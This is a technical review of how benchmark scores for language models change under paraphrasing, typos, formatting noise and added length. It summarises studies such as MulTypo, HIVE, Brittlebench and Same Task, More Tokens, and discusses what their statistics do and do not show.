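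The other results fit this explanation. On SQuAD, where the answer string had to stay the same, substituting synonyms hurt performance only slightly more than changing the syntax. Chataigner and colleagues reworded only the questions in eight MMLU subjects, and the average accuracy of their nine models changed by less than 4% of its original value, sometimes increasing. Romanou and colleagues also found that paraphrasing had small effects in Brittlebench. An evaluator could confirm or rule out the explanation by rewording the question and the options separately.

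Damaged options might also explain a surprising result on MMLU, where larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop). On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that scale does not reliably make models more robust. But if a rewrite makes an item unanswerable, it lowers the scores only of models that were doing better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original MMLU questions, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1% and lost 9.7.

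The comparison between vocabulary and grammar is also uneven because synonym substitution can change many words in nearly any question, while a grammatical rule applies only to sentences with the right structure. A fair test would compare the effects of both kinds of change on the same questions, with a similar amount of editing.

### Why the studies disagree about rankings

Lunardi and colleagues call rankings relatively stable, while Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle. Both found a $\tau$ above 0.9 on MMLU, the benchmark they share. The disagreement comes from SQuAD and AMEGA, which Lunardi and colleagues did not use.

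The standards also differ. Kostić and colleagues count two rankings as strictly equivalent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for $\tau$ is above 0.9. SQuAD with synonyms has a $\tau$ of 0.93 but fails because the lower end is 0.83. It would have passed a looser standard that required only the estimate to be above 0.9. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order between the two rankings, and a $\tau$ of 0.93 means that about nine did.

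A change in rank matters less when the models' scores were close to begin with. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when the questions were reworded with synonyms. Measured by semantic similarity to the correct answer, its score dropped from 94.1 to 92.0, while the four models that overtook it started between 93.7 and 94.0 and ended between 92.1 and 92.5. With 1,000 questions, gaps this small could easily arise by chance. AMEGA has only 20 clinical cases, so its ranking is uncertain even before any rewording.

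The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy. With scores this spread out, most pairs of models will keep their order if every model loses a few points. Closely spaced scores and small test sets may therefore explain more of the disagreement than task difficulty, which Kostić and colleagues emphasise. The results of Faghih and colleagues are consistent with this. Their questions also had open answers, but average accuracy on the paraphrases closely tracked accuracy on the originals across a wide range of scores, with only occasional changes in rank.

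Paraphrasing the questions in a large multiple-choice benchmark is unlikely to reverse one model's ten-point lead over another. A half-point lead may well disappear, but it was already weak evidence for choosing one model over the other.

### Rewording the instruction

Earlier work on paraphrase focused more on instructions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 200 versions of the instruction for each task in two benchmarks, then removed the faulty ones by hand. They scored each version on 100 samples per task. Including a third benchmark, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models. The main test used 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters.

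Small changes in wording had large effects. In a task that asks for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger version of the same model, by 46. A benchmark that used only one of these wordings would therefore have favoured one model over the other.

To measure agreement among many rankings at once, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. Suppose $m$ instructions each rank $n$ models, and add up the ranks that each model receives. If $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then $W$ is $S$ divided by its largest possible value:

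$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\text{max}}}, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \frac{m^2(n^3 - n)}{12}$$

$W$ is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and falls towards 0 as the rankings become unrelated. On the ten tasks from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language exercises, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87.

One reason for the difference may be that an LMENTRY instruction such as "Write a word that does not contain the letter l" is the entire question, so rewording it changes the task description for every item. A BIG-bench Hard item usually states its own problem, and Mizrahi and colleagues also added an example of the answer format to the BIG-bench Hard instructions.

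$W$ is better evidence than the more dramatic reversals they also report, because it uses all the instructions. One model ranked first on a task under one instruction and ninth under another, but they looked for the pair of instructions that agreed least. The 240 instructions make 28,680 pairs, and with only 100 samples per score, some pairs would disagree badly by chance.

The models may have seen some of the machine-written instructions in training, so Mizrahi and colleagues included 14 tasks with instructions that people wrote after the models were trained. The rankings still varied, with $W$ between 0.32 and 0.91.

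They also argue that the right score depends on how it will be used. A company that builds a product around one fixed instruction can search for the best one, so the maximum accuracy is relevant. A developer who wants to describe a model's general ability should report the average across instructions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct reached 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged only 0.17.

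Applying these numbers to current models would require a new test. Part of the variation may also come from the scoring, since the BIG-bench tasks required an exact match with the expected text. Lunardi and colleagues noticed no changes in their models' answers when they modified the instruction, but they did not test this systematically and asked the models only for a single digit.

### The paraphraser's own bias

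Language models tend to write common words in a common order, so when one paraphrases a clumsy or ambiguous question, it may make the question easier. Suppose that unfamiliar wording lowers the tested model's accuracy by five points and the clearer wording raises it by three. The test will show a drop of two points, and the model will look less sensitive to rewording than it is.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, compared human and automatic paraphrases of the same 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. People wrote 7,782 of the paraphrases and two generation systems produced 7,295, and one of the three researchers checked them all. The researchers measured consistency as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. RoBERTa, an older language model that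 they had trained for the task, was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases than on the human ones.

The human paraphrases also differed more from the originals in vocabulary and syntax, partly because people saw the whole problem and could add small details that fitted the situation, while the systems saw only the sentence to be reworded. The comparison therefore shows that automatic paraphrases can understate brittleness, but it does not show that their tidier language is the reason, since their smaller edits could have had the same effect.

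Free paraphrases can also hide opposing effects. Chataigner and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose by 1.92% of its original value when the text became more formal and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. The average change across all five kinds of rewording was only −0.12%. A paraphraser that tends to produce formal language would have made the model look more accurate. However, some of their larger effects come from small groups of questions. Gemma3-12B's drop of almost 12% on abstract algebra involves only about 100 questions, and it came from the change of voice, the hardest rewording to generate correctly.

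A model may find its own wording easier than another model's. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used the same two small models to write the paraphrased questions and to answer them. Accuracy fell, but this method could understate the drop. Chataigner and colleagues avoided the problem by not testing the models that wrote their paraphrases.

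So far there is little sign that models have a large advantage on questions they reworded themselves. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the synonyms and also took the test. It lost 9.3 points on MMLU, about as much as GPT-5-mini and Mistral-Large, which had similar original scores. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini both reworded the questions and answered them. Its results varied less between wordings than those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but not on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

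Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase each question before answering it, and six of them gave more correct answers on SimpleQA. Most of the six also gave many more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions, so the gain may not mean that a model's own wording helps. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%.

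An evaluator can test for an own-wording advantage with a second paraphraser. Let $D_{M,g}$ be the drop in accuracy of model $M$ on paraphrases by $g$. Model A wrote one set of paraphrases, $a$, an unrelated model wrote another set, $b$, and a third model, C, wrote neither. Then

$$\text{Advantage of A} = (D_{A,b} - D_{A,a}) - (D_{C,b} - D_{C,a})$$

If A drops by three points on its own paraphrases and six on the others, it seems to have a three-point advantage on its own. But if C drops by five points on A's paraphrases and six on the others, the second set is one point harder in general, which leaves A an advantage of two points. All the drops should be measured on the same items, since each paraphraser will fail on different ones.

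A second paraphrasing model can't reveal a tendency it shares with the first, such as tidying up awkward sentences, so the evaluator needs people to paraphrase at least a sample of the items. These writers should see the whole item but not the automatic paraphrase, and they should not use a chatbot. Other people should then check the results. The evaluator should compare human and automatic paraphrases that change a similar share of the words. Otherwise, a larger drop in score on the human ones may only mean that people made bigger changes.

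## Adding typos, spacing and formatting noise

Evaluators can add noise to a question by misspelling words, removing spaces or inserting stray quotation marks. This keeps most of the wording, which a paraphrase would change. Careless edits can change what the question asks, so evaluators first have to decide which parts of the text to protect.

### Injecting typos step by step

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a typo generator that imitates a person typing. The procedure has seven steps when a seed and some extra protection are added for benchmark use.

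1. Mark the protected text. MulTypo skips any word that contains a number, in digits or in letters. An evaluator should also protect names, units, formulas, code and the answer options.

2. Start the random number generator from a seed. If the seed depends on the item's identifier, each question gets the same typos even when the evaluator adds or removes other questions.

3. Set the number of typos, $k = \text{round}(\tau n)$, where $n$ is the number of words and $\tau$ is the typo rate.

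4. Draw a word. Longer words attract more typos, so word $w_i$ has the probability
$$p(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$
where $|w_i|$ is its length in letters.

5. Draw an operation: replace a letter with a neighbouring key, insert an extra letter, delete a letter, or swap two adjacent letters. MulTypo swaps only letters that a touch typist types with different hands, because such errors often happen when the hands fall out of step.

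6. Draw a position in the word, favouring the later letters.

7. Make the edit, halve the word's weight so that the typos spread out, and return to step 4 until the text has $k$ typos.

Take the sentence "A bakery sold 40 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday." It has 13 words, so a rate of 0.2 gives 2.6, which rounds to three typos. The evaluator protects "40", "half" and the two days. Among the other nine words, "bakery" has a 15% chance of coming up in the first draw, and each "on" has a 9% chance. Suppose the program draws "bakery", "sold" and "loaves". It swaps the last two letters of "bakery", replaces the "d" in "sold" with the neighbouring "f", and deletes the "e" from "loaves":

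"A bakeyr solf 40 loavs on Monday and half as many on Tuesday."

Zhao and colleagues protect numbers from the added typos so that a reader can still work out the answer. Without this protection, one slip could change "40" to "50", or 5 mm to 5 nm, and the stored answer would be wrong. They accept that this makes the noise a little less realistic. They also leave the task instructions clean so that the typos affect only the question.

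Code also needs protection, because models can copy the noise into their programs and break them. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, Romanou and colleagues found that word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models wrote, for example, "numbe r" for a variable called "number", and the programs no longer ran. The logic was often intact, so these scores are a poor measure of how well the models understood the noisy instructions.

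A typo generator can turn a word into another correctly spelled word, which a spelling check will miss. In *LANTERN*, a robustness test for small open models (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), one question asks which fallacy "happens when someone concludes" something. The typo generator changed "when" to "which", breaking the grammar.

### What typos do to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled one usually breaks into several. If every word in the bakery sentence is one token, the typos might have this effect (the exact pieces depend on the model):

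| | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A · bakery · sold · 40 · loaves · on · Monday · and · half · as · many · on · Tuesday · . | 14 |
| With typos | A · b · ake · yr · sol · f · 40 · lo · av · s · on · Monday · and · half · as · many · on · Tuesday · . | 19 |

The noisy version keeps 11 of the 14 original tokens (79%) and adds eight new ones, for a total of 19. Inserting "you know" into the clean sentence would add tokens without removing any of the original ones.

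*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) measured both shares for a range of typing and dictation errors. The share of surviving tokens predicted how much accuracy a model lost (a correlation of 0.79), while extra tokens did little harm.

To explain why typos hurt performance, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They found that fragments of misspelled words receive a large share of the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. On 100 problems from GSM8K, typos in 10% of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 34 points. Restoring the internal representations of the original tokens recovered 56% of the loss. Restoring only the original attention pattern lowered the score further, because the model then attended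 to the right positions but the representations there were still those of the misspelled text. Restoring both recovered 71%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 24% to 88%.

### Keyboards, dictation and scanners

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether typos looked natural. Each person saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simpler generator that ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people judged 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the others. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did not do better.

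They also compared both generators with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, using Gemma-3-4b-it in English, German, French and Hindi. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 53.8 with MulTypo's typos in 10% of the words, 53.3 with the Wikipedia errors and 46.9 with the simpler generator. At 70%, the scores were 38.8, 16.4 and 12.0. MulTypo's typos therefore had nearly the same effect as the Wikipedia errors at 10% but were much less harmful at 70%. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one with a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap.

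Hu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from imitating the keyboard. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and phi-4 on three sets of arithmetic problems, HumanEval and two multiple-choice benchmarks. Their suite, HIVE, simulates both typing and dictation. Averaging its results over the six benchmarks gives these drops:

| Change to the question | Average drop in points |
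|---|---|
| Random letter in place of the right one | 3.6 |
| Neighbouring key in place of the right one | 3.1 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 1.6 |
| Neighbouring key struck as well as the right one | 1.1 |
| Letter doubled | 0.8 |
| Space missed between two words | 0.4 |
| Words such as "um" added to the written question | 2.6 |
| Words replaced with others that sound the same | 0.3 |
| Question rewritten as prepared speech | 2.5 |
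| Question rewritten as casual speech | 4.6 |
| Question compressed, as by a dictation tool | 15.3 |

The mildest typing errors leave all the original letters in place. Most of the simulated speech lowered accuracy more than the typing errors did. Hesitations were not the main reason, because deleting them from the casual version did not improve accuracy. Compression lowered it by far the most, partly because it sometimes removed information. When Hu and colleagues counted only items that an LLM judge rated as unchanged in meaning, the relative loss fell from 24.1% to 14.9%.

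The speech was simulated. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote the questions in a spoken style, and simple rules added the hesitations and sound-alike words. The results therefore show how sensitive the models are to certain features of transcripts, but not how often real speech recognition produces them. On arithmetic and code, where the model has to construct its answer, simulated speech lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typed input did. There was no difference on the multiple-choice sets, so a multiple-choice benchmark could miss most of the harm from dictation.

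Software that reads scanned pages confuses characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m" or the letter O and zero. Neither MulTypo nor HIVE simulates these errors, and swapping neighbouring keys is a poor substitute because the characters on them seldom look alike. The software also misreads digits, so an evaluator who protects every number will leave out some of the most harmful errors. MulTypo doesn't cover phone typing either, where autocorrect may turn a typo into a correctly spelled wrong word, which can be harder to recover from than a misspelling.

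### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, from Meta, covers a wider range of surface changes and includes two leading commercial models. Romanou and colleagues divide its perturbations into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- Prompt padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
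- Prompt augmentation: an added persona, emotional plea or explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: new vocabulary, new syntax or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

The main test uses six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table gives the drops reported in the October 2026 revision, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

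| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
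| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each drop comes from the perturbation that hurt the model most in that group, so it is larger than the typical effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points when every character had a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces, which hardly anyone would type. It lost 4.28 points to typos and an average of 3.2 across all six word-level changes. GPT-5 lost an average of 5.5 points across the same six changes, and typos lowered its score the most. The typo noise is also heavy, because the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo.

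Taking the worst case also makes it hard to compare the groups. The word-level group has six perturbations and the others have three, and the worst of six tends to be more harmful than the worst of three even if all the perturbations are equally harmful on average.

The table also does not establish that Claude Opus 4.5 tolerates word-level noise better than GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. The intervals overlap widely because the effects differ so much between benchmarks.

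The 21.61-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B comes from the quotation marks. Padding with spaces or line breaks lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 and 3.3 points. With the quotation marks, its accuracy fell to 21.9%, and to 10.7% in a second test that included worked examples in the prompt. Guessing should get 20% to 25% of the questions right, so a failure to understand them probably doesn't explain the 10.7%. More likely, many responses had no answer in the required tag, and the scorer counts only answers in that tag. If so, much of the drop reflects a failure to follow the answer format.

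The scores on open-ended questions are also hard to interpret. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points. Augmentation raised Llama's score by 11.8 points. A persona or an emotional plea can't improve a model's ability to do arithmetic, so the original prompt was probably lowering Llama's score.

Romanou and colleagues repeated part of the test on three more small models, using MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. The worst padding lowered scores by 16.6 points for Gemma 3 4B, 17.7 for Mistral-8B-Instruct and 8.0 for Phi-4-mini, while the worst word-level change lowered them by between 2.8 and 6.0 points. Models outside the Llama and Qwen families are therefore also sensitive to padding.

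### How damage grows with the amount of noise

Many of these tests use more typos than most people make. Kodavali and Singh alter up to 50% of the words in a question, and Zhao and colleagues up to 70%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about legal help for people without a lawyer, places a typo every two, three or four words. Results at 5% or 10% are more relevant to ordinary typing.

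Hu and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in three benchmarks and tested two models. Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of the words had an error, then fell quickly. On GSM8K, it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word was misspelled. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, probably because a reader can often guess a word with one wrong letter but not one with three.

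Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with varying amounts of noise in the prompts. Performance declined fairly steadily with more typos and dropped sharply with more quotation marks. Extra spaces and line breaks at the ends of the prompt had small, irregular effects.

Zhu and colleagues report much larger losses from light noise. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 69% on clean GSM8K problems. Neighbouring-key errors in 5% of the words reduced the average to 62%, and errors in 30% of the words reduced it to 19%. With swapped letters, the averages were 55% and 11%, respectively.

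Damaged numbers probably account for much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues kept typos out of numbers, while Zhu and colleagues found that numeric tokens dominated the failures on GSM8K. Swapping two characters can turn 12 into 21, which changes the problem and its answer. Swaps did more harm than neighbouring-key errors to all four models on GSM8K, but less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Keyboard noise also lowered scores by 30 points on a set of Chinese mathematics problems. Chinese characters have no neighbouring keys, so this noise would change little except digits and Latin letters.

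Numbers can't explain all of the losses, however, because neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words also lowered the four models' BoolQ scores by 7 to 12 points. The results also vary within the study, which is another reason for caution. Swaps in 10% of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 28 points in the main test but by 1.2 points in a separate controlled experiment.

GPT-5.4, the newest model in these tests, was not clearly more robust than the older GPT-4o. With neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words, the average over the four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% for GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode off, and from 87.8% to 79.8% for GPT-4o. With swaps, the drops were 5.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.0 for GPT-4o.

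Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to typos in some model families but not in others. At a 10% typo rate across all their languages, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its original score and the largest lost 3.7%. For Qwen3, the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. In English alone, the average score rose by about one point for Gemma 3 and fell by 3.5 points for Qwen3 and 1.7 for OLMo 2. These English results are probably the best available estimates of how light, realistic typing errors affect small open models when the numbers in the input are intact.

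### Pairs and chains

A real message may contain several kinds of noise at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by two perturbations at once. Most pairs did more damage than a single perturbation, and the two perturbations seldom cancelled each other out. The largest drop in accuracy was about 45%, but this was the worst result from a large grid of pairs, tested on only one model and one benchmark.

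The order of the edits also mattered, as it does in Tran's tool. One reason may be that an early edit can keep a later one from applying. If a program deletes stopwords and then merges words, "the capital of the country" becomes "capitalcountry". If it merges "of" and "the" first, "ofthe" stays in the question because it is not on the stopword list. An evaluator should therefore report the order along with the settings.

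*AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) takes 22 operations for altering multiple-choice questions and chains them into longer sequences. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, GLM-4, Mistral-small, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on four MMLU subjects. The only operation that is pure noise scatters symbols through the question and options, as in "Ac#c#o%rding". It lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average.

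They conclude that two operations together often lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, but this holds for only two of the five pairs they report. Adding irrelevant options lowered scores by 4.0 points and shuffling the options lowered them by 2.9, while doing both lowered them by 9.5. But adding plausible wrong options lowered scores by 7.5 points the first time and by only 0.4 more when repeated.

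The longest chains had four or five steps. One chain changed the option labels, shuffled the options, scattered symbols, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and put the options before the question. It lowered accuracy by an average of 52.9 points on what appear to be the world history questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 14.8%, which is below chance for four options.

This result is weak evidence about noise because the chain also changes the correct option. By itself, replacing that option with "None of the above" lowered GPT-4's score by 35 points. A chain of operations written by a language model lowered scores by 28.8 points on average, but Wu and Liu describe one of its steps as rewording the question in one place and as reversing its logic in another. When only the logic was reversed, the drop was 49.9 points on the history questions. A third chain, which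 reworded the options, added wrong ones and shuffled them, lowered scores by 23.0 points.

An evaluator can find out which edits in a chain lower a model's score by scoring the model after each edit and repeating the test with one edit left out. A chain meant to measure brittleness should contain only edits that preserve the input's meaning.

### Whether reasoning helps

A model prompted to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, might work out what a misspelled word should be. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typos, deleting stopwords and inserting extra spaces. Without chain-of-thought, noise lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points, which is only about a seventh smaller. Noise also made the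 reasoning slightly worse, according to GPT-5, which graded it.

Both drops are much smaller than Claude's average drop of 5.1 points under the same three perturbations in the main test. The reasoning analysis left out questions where the software could not extract an answer, and it counted every question equally, which gives large benchmarks such as MMLU more weight. Either difference could have reduced the drop. If leaving out those questions was the main reason, part of Claude's loss in the main test came from the format of its answers.

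Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Zhu and colleagues found that it made GPT-5.4 more fragile. When 10% of the words had neighbouring-key errors, the model lost 14.7 points in thinking mode and 9.3 without it, although its scores on clean inputs were almost the same in both modes. Neither spell-checking nor asking the model to repair the question first reliably helped their models. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving models a budget of thinking tokens recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors, but it did not help with casual or prepared speech and worsened results on compressed speech.

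DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 6.8 points in Wu and Liu's five-step chain, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, lost 45.1. The chain mostly rearranges the question and changes its options, so the difference may be due more to unfamiliar formats than to spelling.

The conflicting results on typing errors might be explained by whether numbers were protected from typos. A model that thinks for longer can work out that "loavs" means "loaves", but it can't recover the original number if a typo has changed 40 to 50. This would not explain why thinking made GPT-5.4 worse. Testing GPT-5.4 in both modes on the same questions, with and without protected numbers, would show how much of its loss comes from changed digits.

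## Changing the length of the input

An evaluator can lengthen a prompt by adding text around the question, or rewrite the question itself to make it longer or shorter. Both kinds of change affect more than the length, so length alone may not explain a drop in accuracy.

### Four operations

With its question included, the earlier bakery problem reads, "A bakery sold 40 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many did it sell in total?" The answer is 60.

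| Operation | Example | What can change besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Prepend meaningless filler | "plim torvek sanud grell ..." for thousands of words, then the problem | The position of the problem in the input |
| Add topical but irrelevant sentences | "The bakery employs 6 people." | Distraction, because the model may use the 6 |
| Expand the wording | "Monday was cold, but by closing time customers had taken home 40 loaves ..." | The phrasing, the distance between the facts, the difficulty of finding them |
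| Compress the wording | "Bakery: 40 loaves Mon, half Tue. Total?" | Lost information, and lost grammar that helped a reader |

Filler in this sense is hundreds or thousands of tokens long, far more than the few quotation marks or spaces in Brittlebench's padding. Evaluators need to check that the sentences they add are irrelevant, since one like "It sold another 10 on Monday evening" would change the answer.

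An evaluator can find out which side effect matters by building variants that differ in one respect at a time. Let $F$ be the facts of a problem, $Q$ its question, $Z$ a block of filler, and $T$ a block of on-topic but irrelevant sentences with as many tokens as $Z$.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| $ZFQ$ with $FQ$ | The problem, and the distance from facts to question | Added length, including the later position of the problem |
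| $FZQ$ with $ZFQ$ | Total length and filler | Distance between facts and question |
| $TFQ$ with $ZFQ$ | Total length and position | Distraction by topical text |
| Expanded problem with a short paraphrase plus filler | Total length | Facts spread through a story |
| Compressed problem plus filler with $FQ$ | Total length | Lost information or grammar, apart from the effect of the filler |

The last two comparisons are less well controlled than the others, because an expansion and a paraphrase will never use quite the same words, and padding a compressed question adds filler that the original lacks. Using several different blocks of filler is better than using one, because a single block may happen to help or hurt performance.

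### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Most early tests added sentences related to the problem's topic. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to GSM8K problems and found that accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

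The GSM-IC test set uses 100 problems and inserts one distracting sentence before the final question, according to *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023). Sentences on the same topic as the problem reduce performance the most. A later dataset, GSM-PLUS, also inserts topic-related sentences, and *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that these sentences significantly reduced performance even in larger and more advanced models.

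Added length can't be the main cause when a single sentence does the damage. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varied the number of distractors directly, using mathematics problems that a program generates from a graph of dependent quantities. The error rate roughly followed a power law. If $m$ is the number of distractors, then

$$\text{error rate} \approx a\,m^{\delta}$$

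where the exponent $\delta$ grows with the number of reasoning steps. Doubling the distractors multiplies the errors by $2^{\delta}$, which is about 1.4 if $\delta$ is 0.5 and 2 if $\delta$ is 1. Distractors therefore do more harm in problems with many steps. They led models to choose the wrong reasoning path, but also to make more arithmetic mistakes.

### Separating length from retrieval

A model that fails on a long input may have failed to find the relevant facts. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) controls for this with a dataset of true-or-false questions that each require two facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. It embeds the two paragraphs containing these facts in inputs of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. The padding was copies of the same paragraphs, paragraphs from other items, or passages from books. The key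 paragraphs appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end, or scattered through the text.

Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68% when inputs were padded to 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy was often highest when the key paragraphs came last, and it fell furthest when they were scattered. It also declined when the padding only repeated the key paragraphs and so added no irrelevant text.

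Book passages mostly hurt performance more than paragraphs from other items, despite the finding that on-topic sentences distract most. This may be because Levy and colleagues excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or places in the question, while an irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem usually belongs to the same story and may supply a number that fits the calculation.

Some of the accuracy loss came from models failing to follow instructions. As inputs grew longer, models more often declined to answer, which counted as an error, and some became biased toward answering "false". When asked to reason first, many increasingly gave the answer before the reasoning.

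Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further in ruling out failed retrieval as the cause of lower accuracy. They put the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and essays in between, and separately asked the model to recite the facts and question word for word. With MMLU problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 without error, but its accuracy still dropped by 24.2%.

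They then removed the distraction in two stages. Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the drop in performance but did not eliminate it. Next they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost between 19.6 and 50.0 points on the four tasks and Mistral-7B lost between 7.9 and 34.0.

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, but their masking test specifically changes the distance between the facts and the question. In another test, they put the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the models could attend to the spaces. Masking the spaces in front of the facts would rule out both distance and attention to the spaces as explanations.

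The effect was also much weaker in larger commercial models. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model, however, fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. This is well below chance, probably because the scorer could not read an answer in many of its responses.

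### The Illusion of Robustness

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether eight recent models' results on individual items change in ways that cancel out in the average. Their filler is random strings of three to eight letters, from which they removed anything resembling a common English word. They made ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and sent one as a separate message before each question.

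The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA, with 190 from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Each model answered every question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it (twice for each context), for a total of 540,800 responses across all models. The models ran with reasoning off, or on the lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

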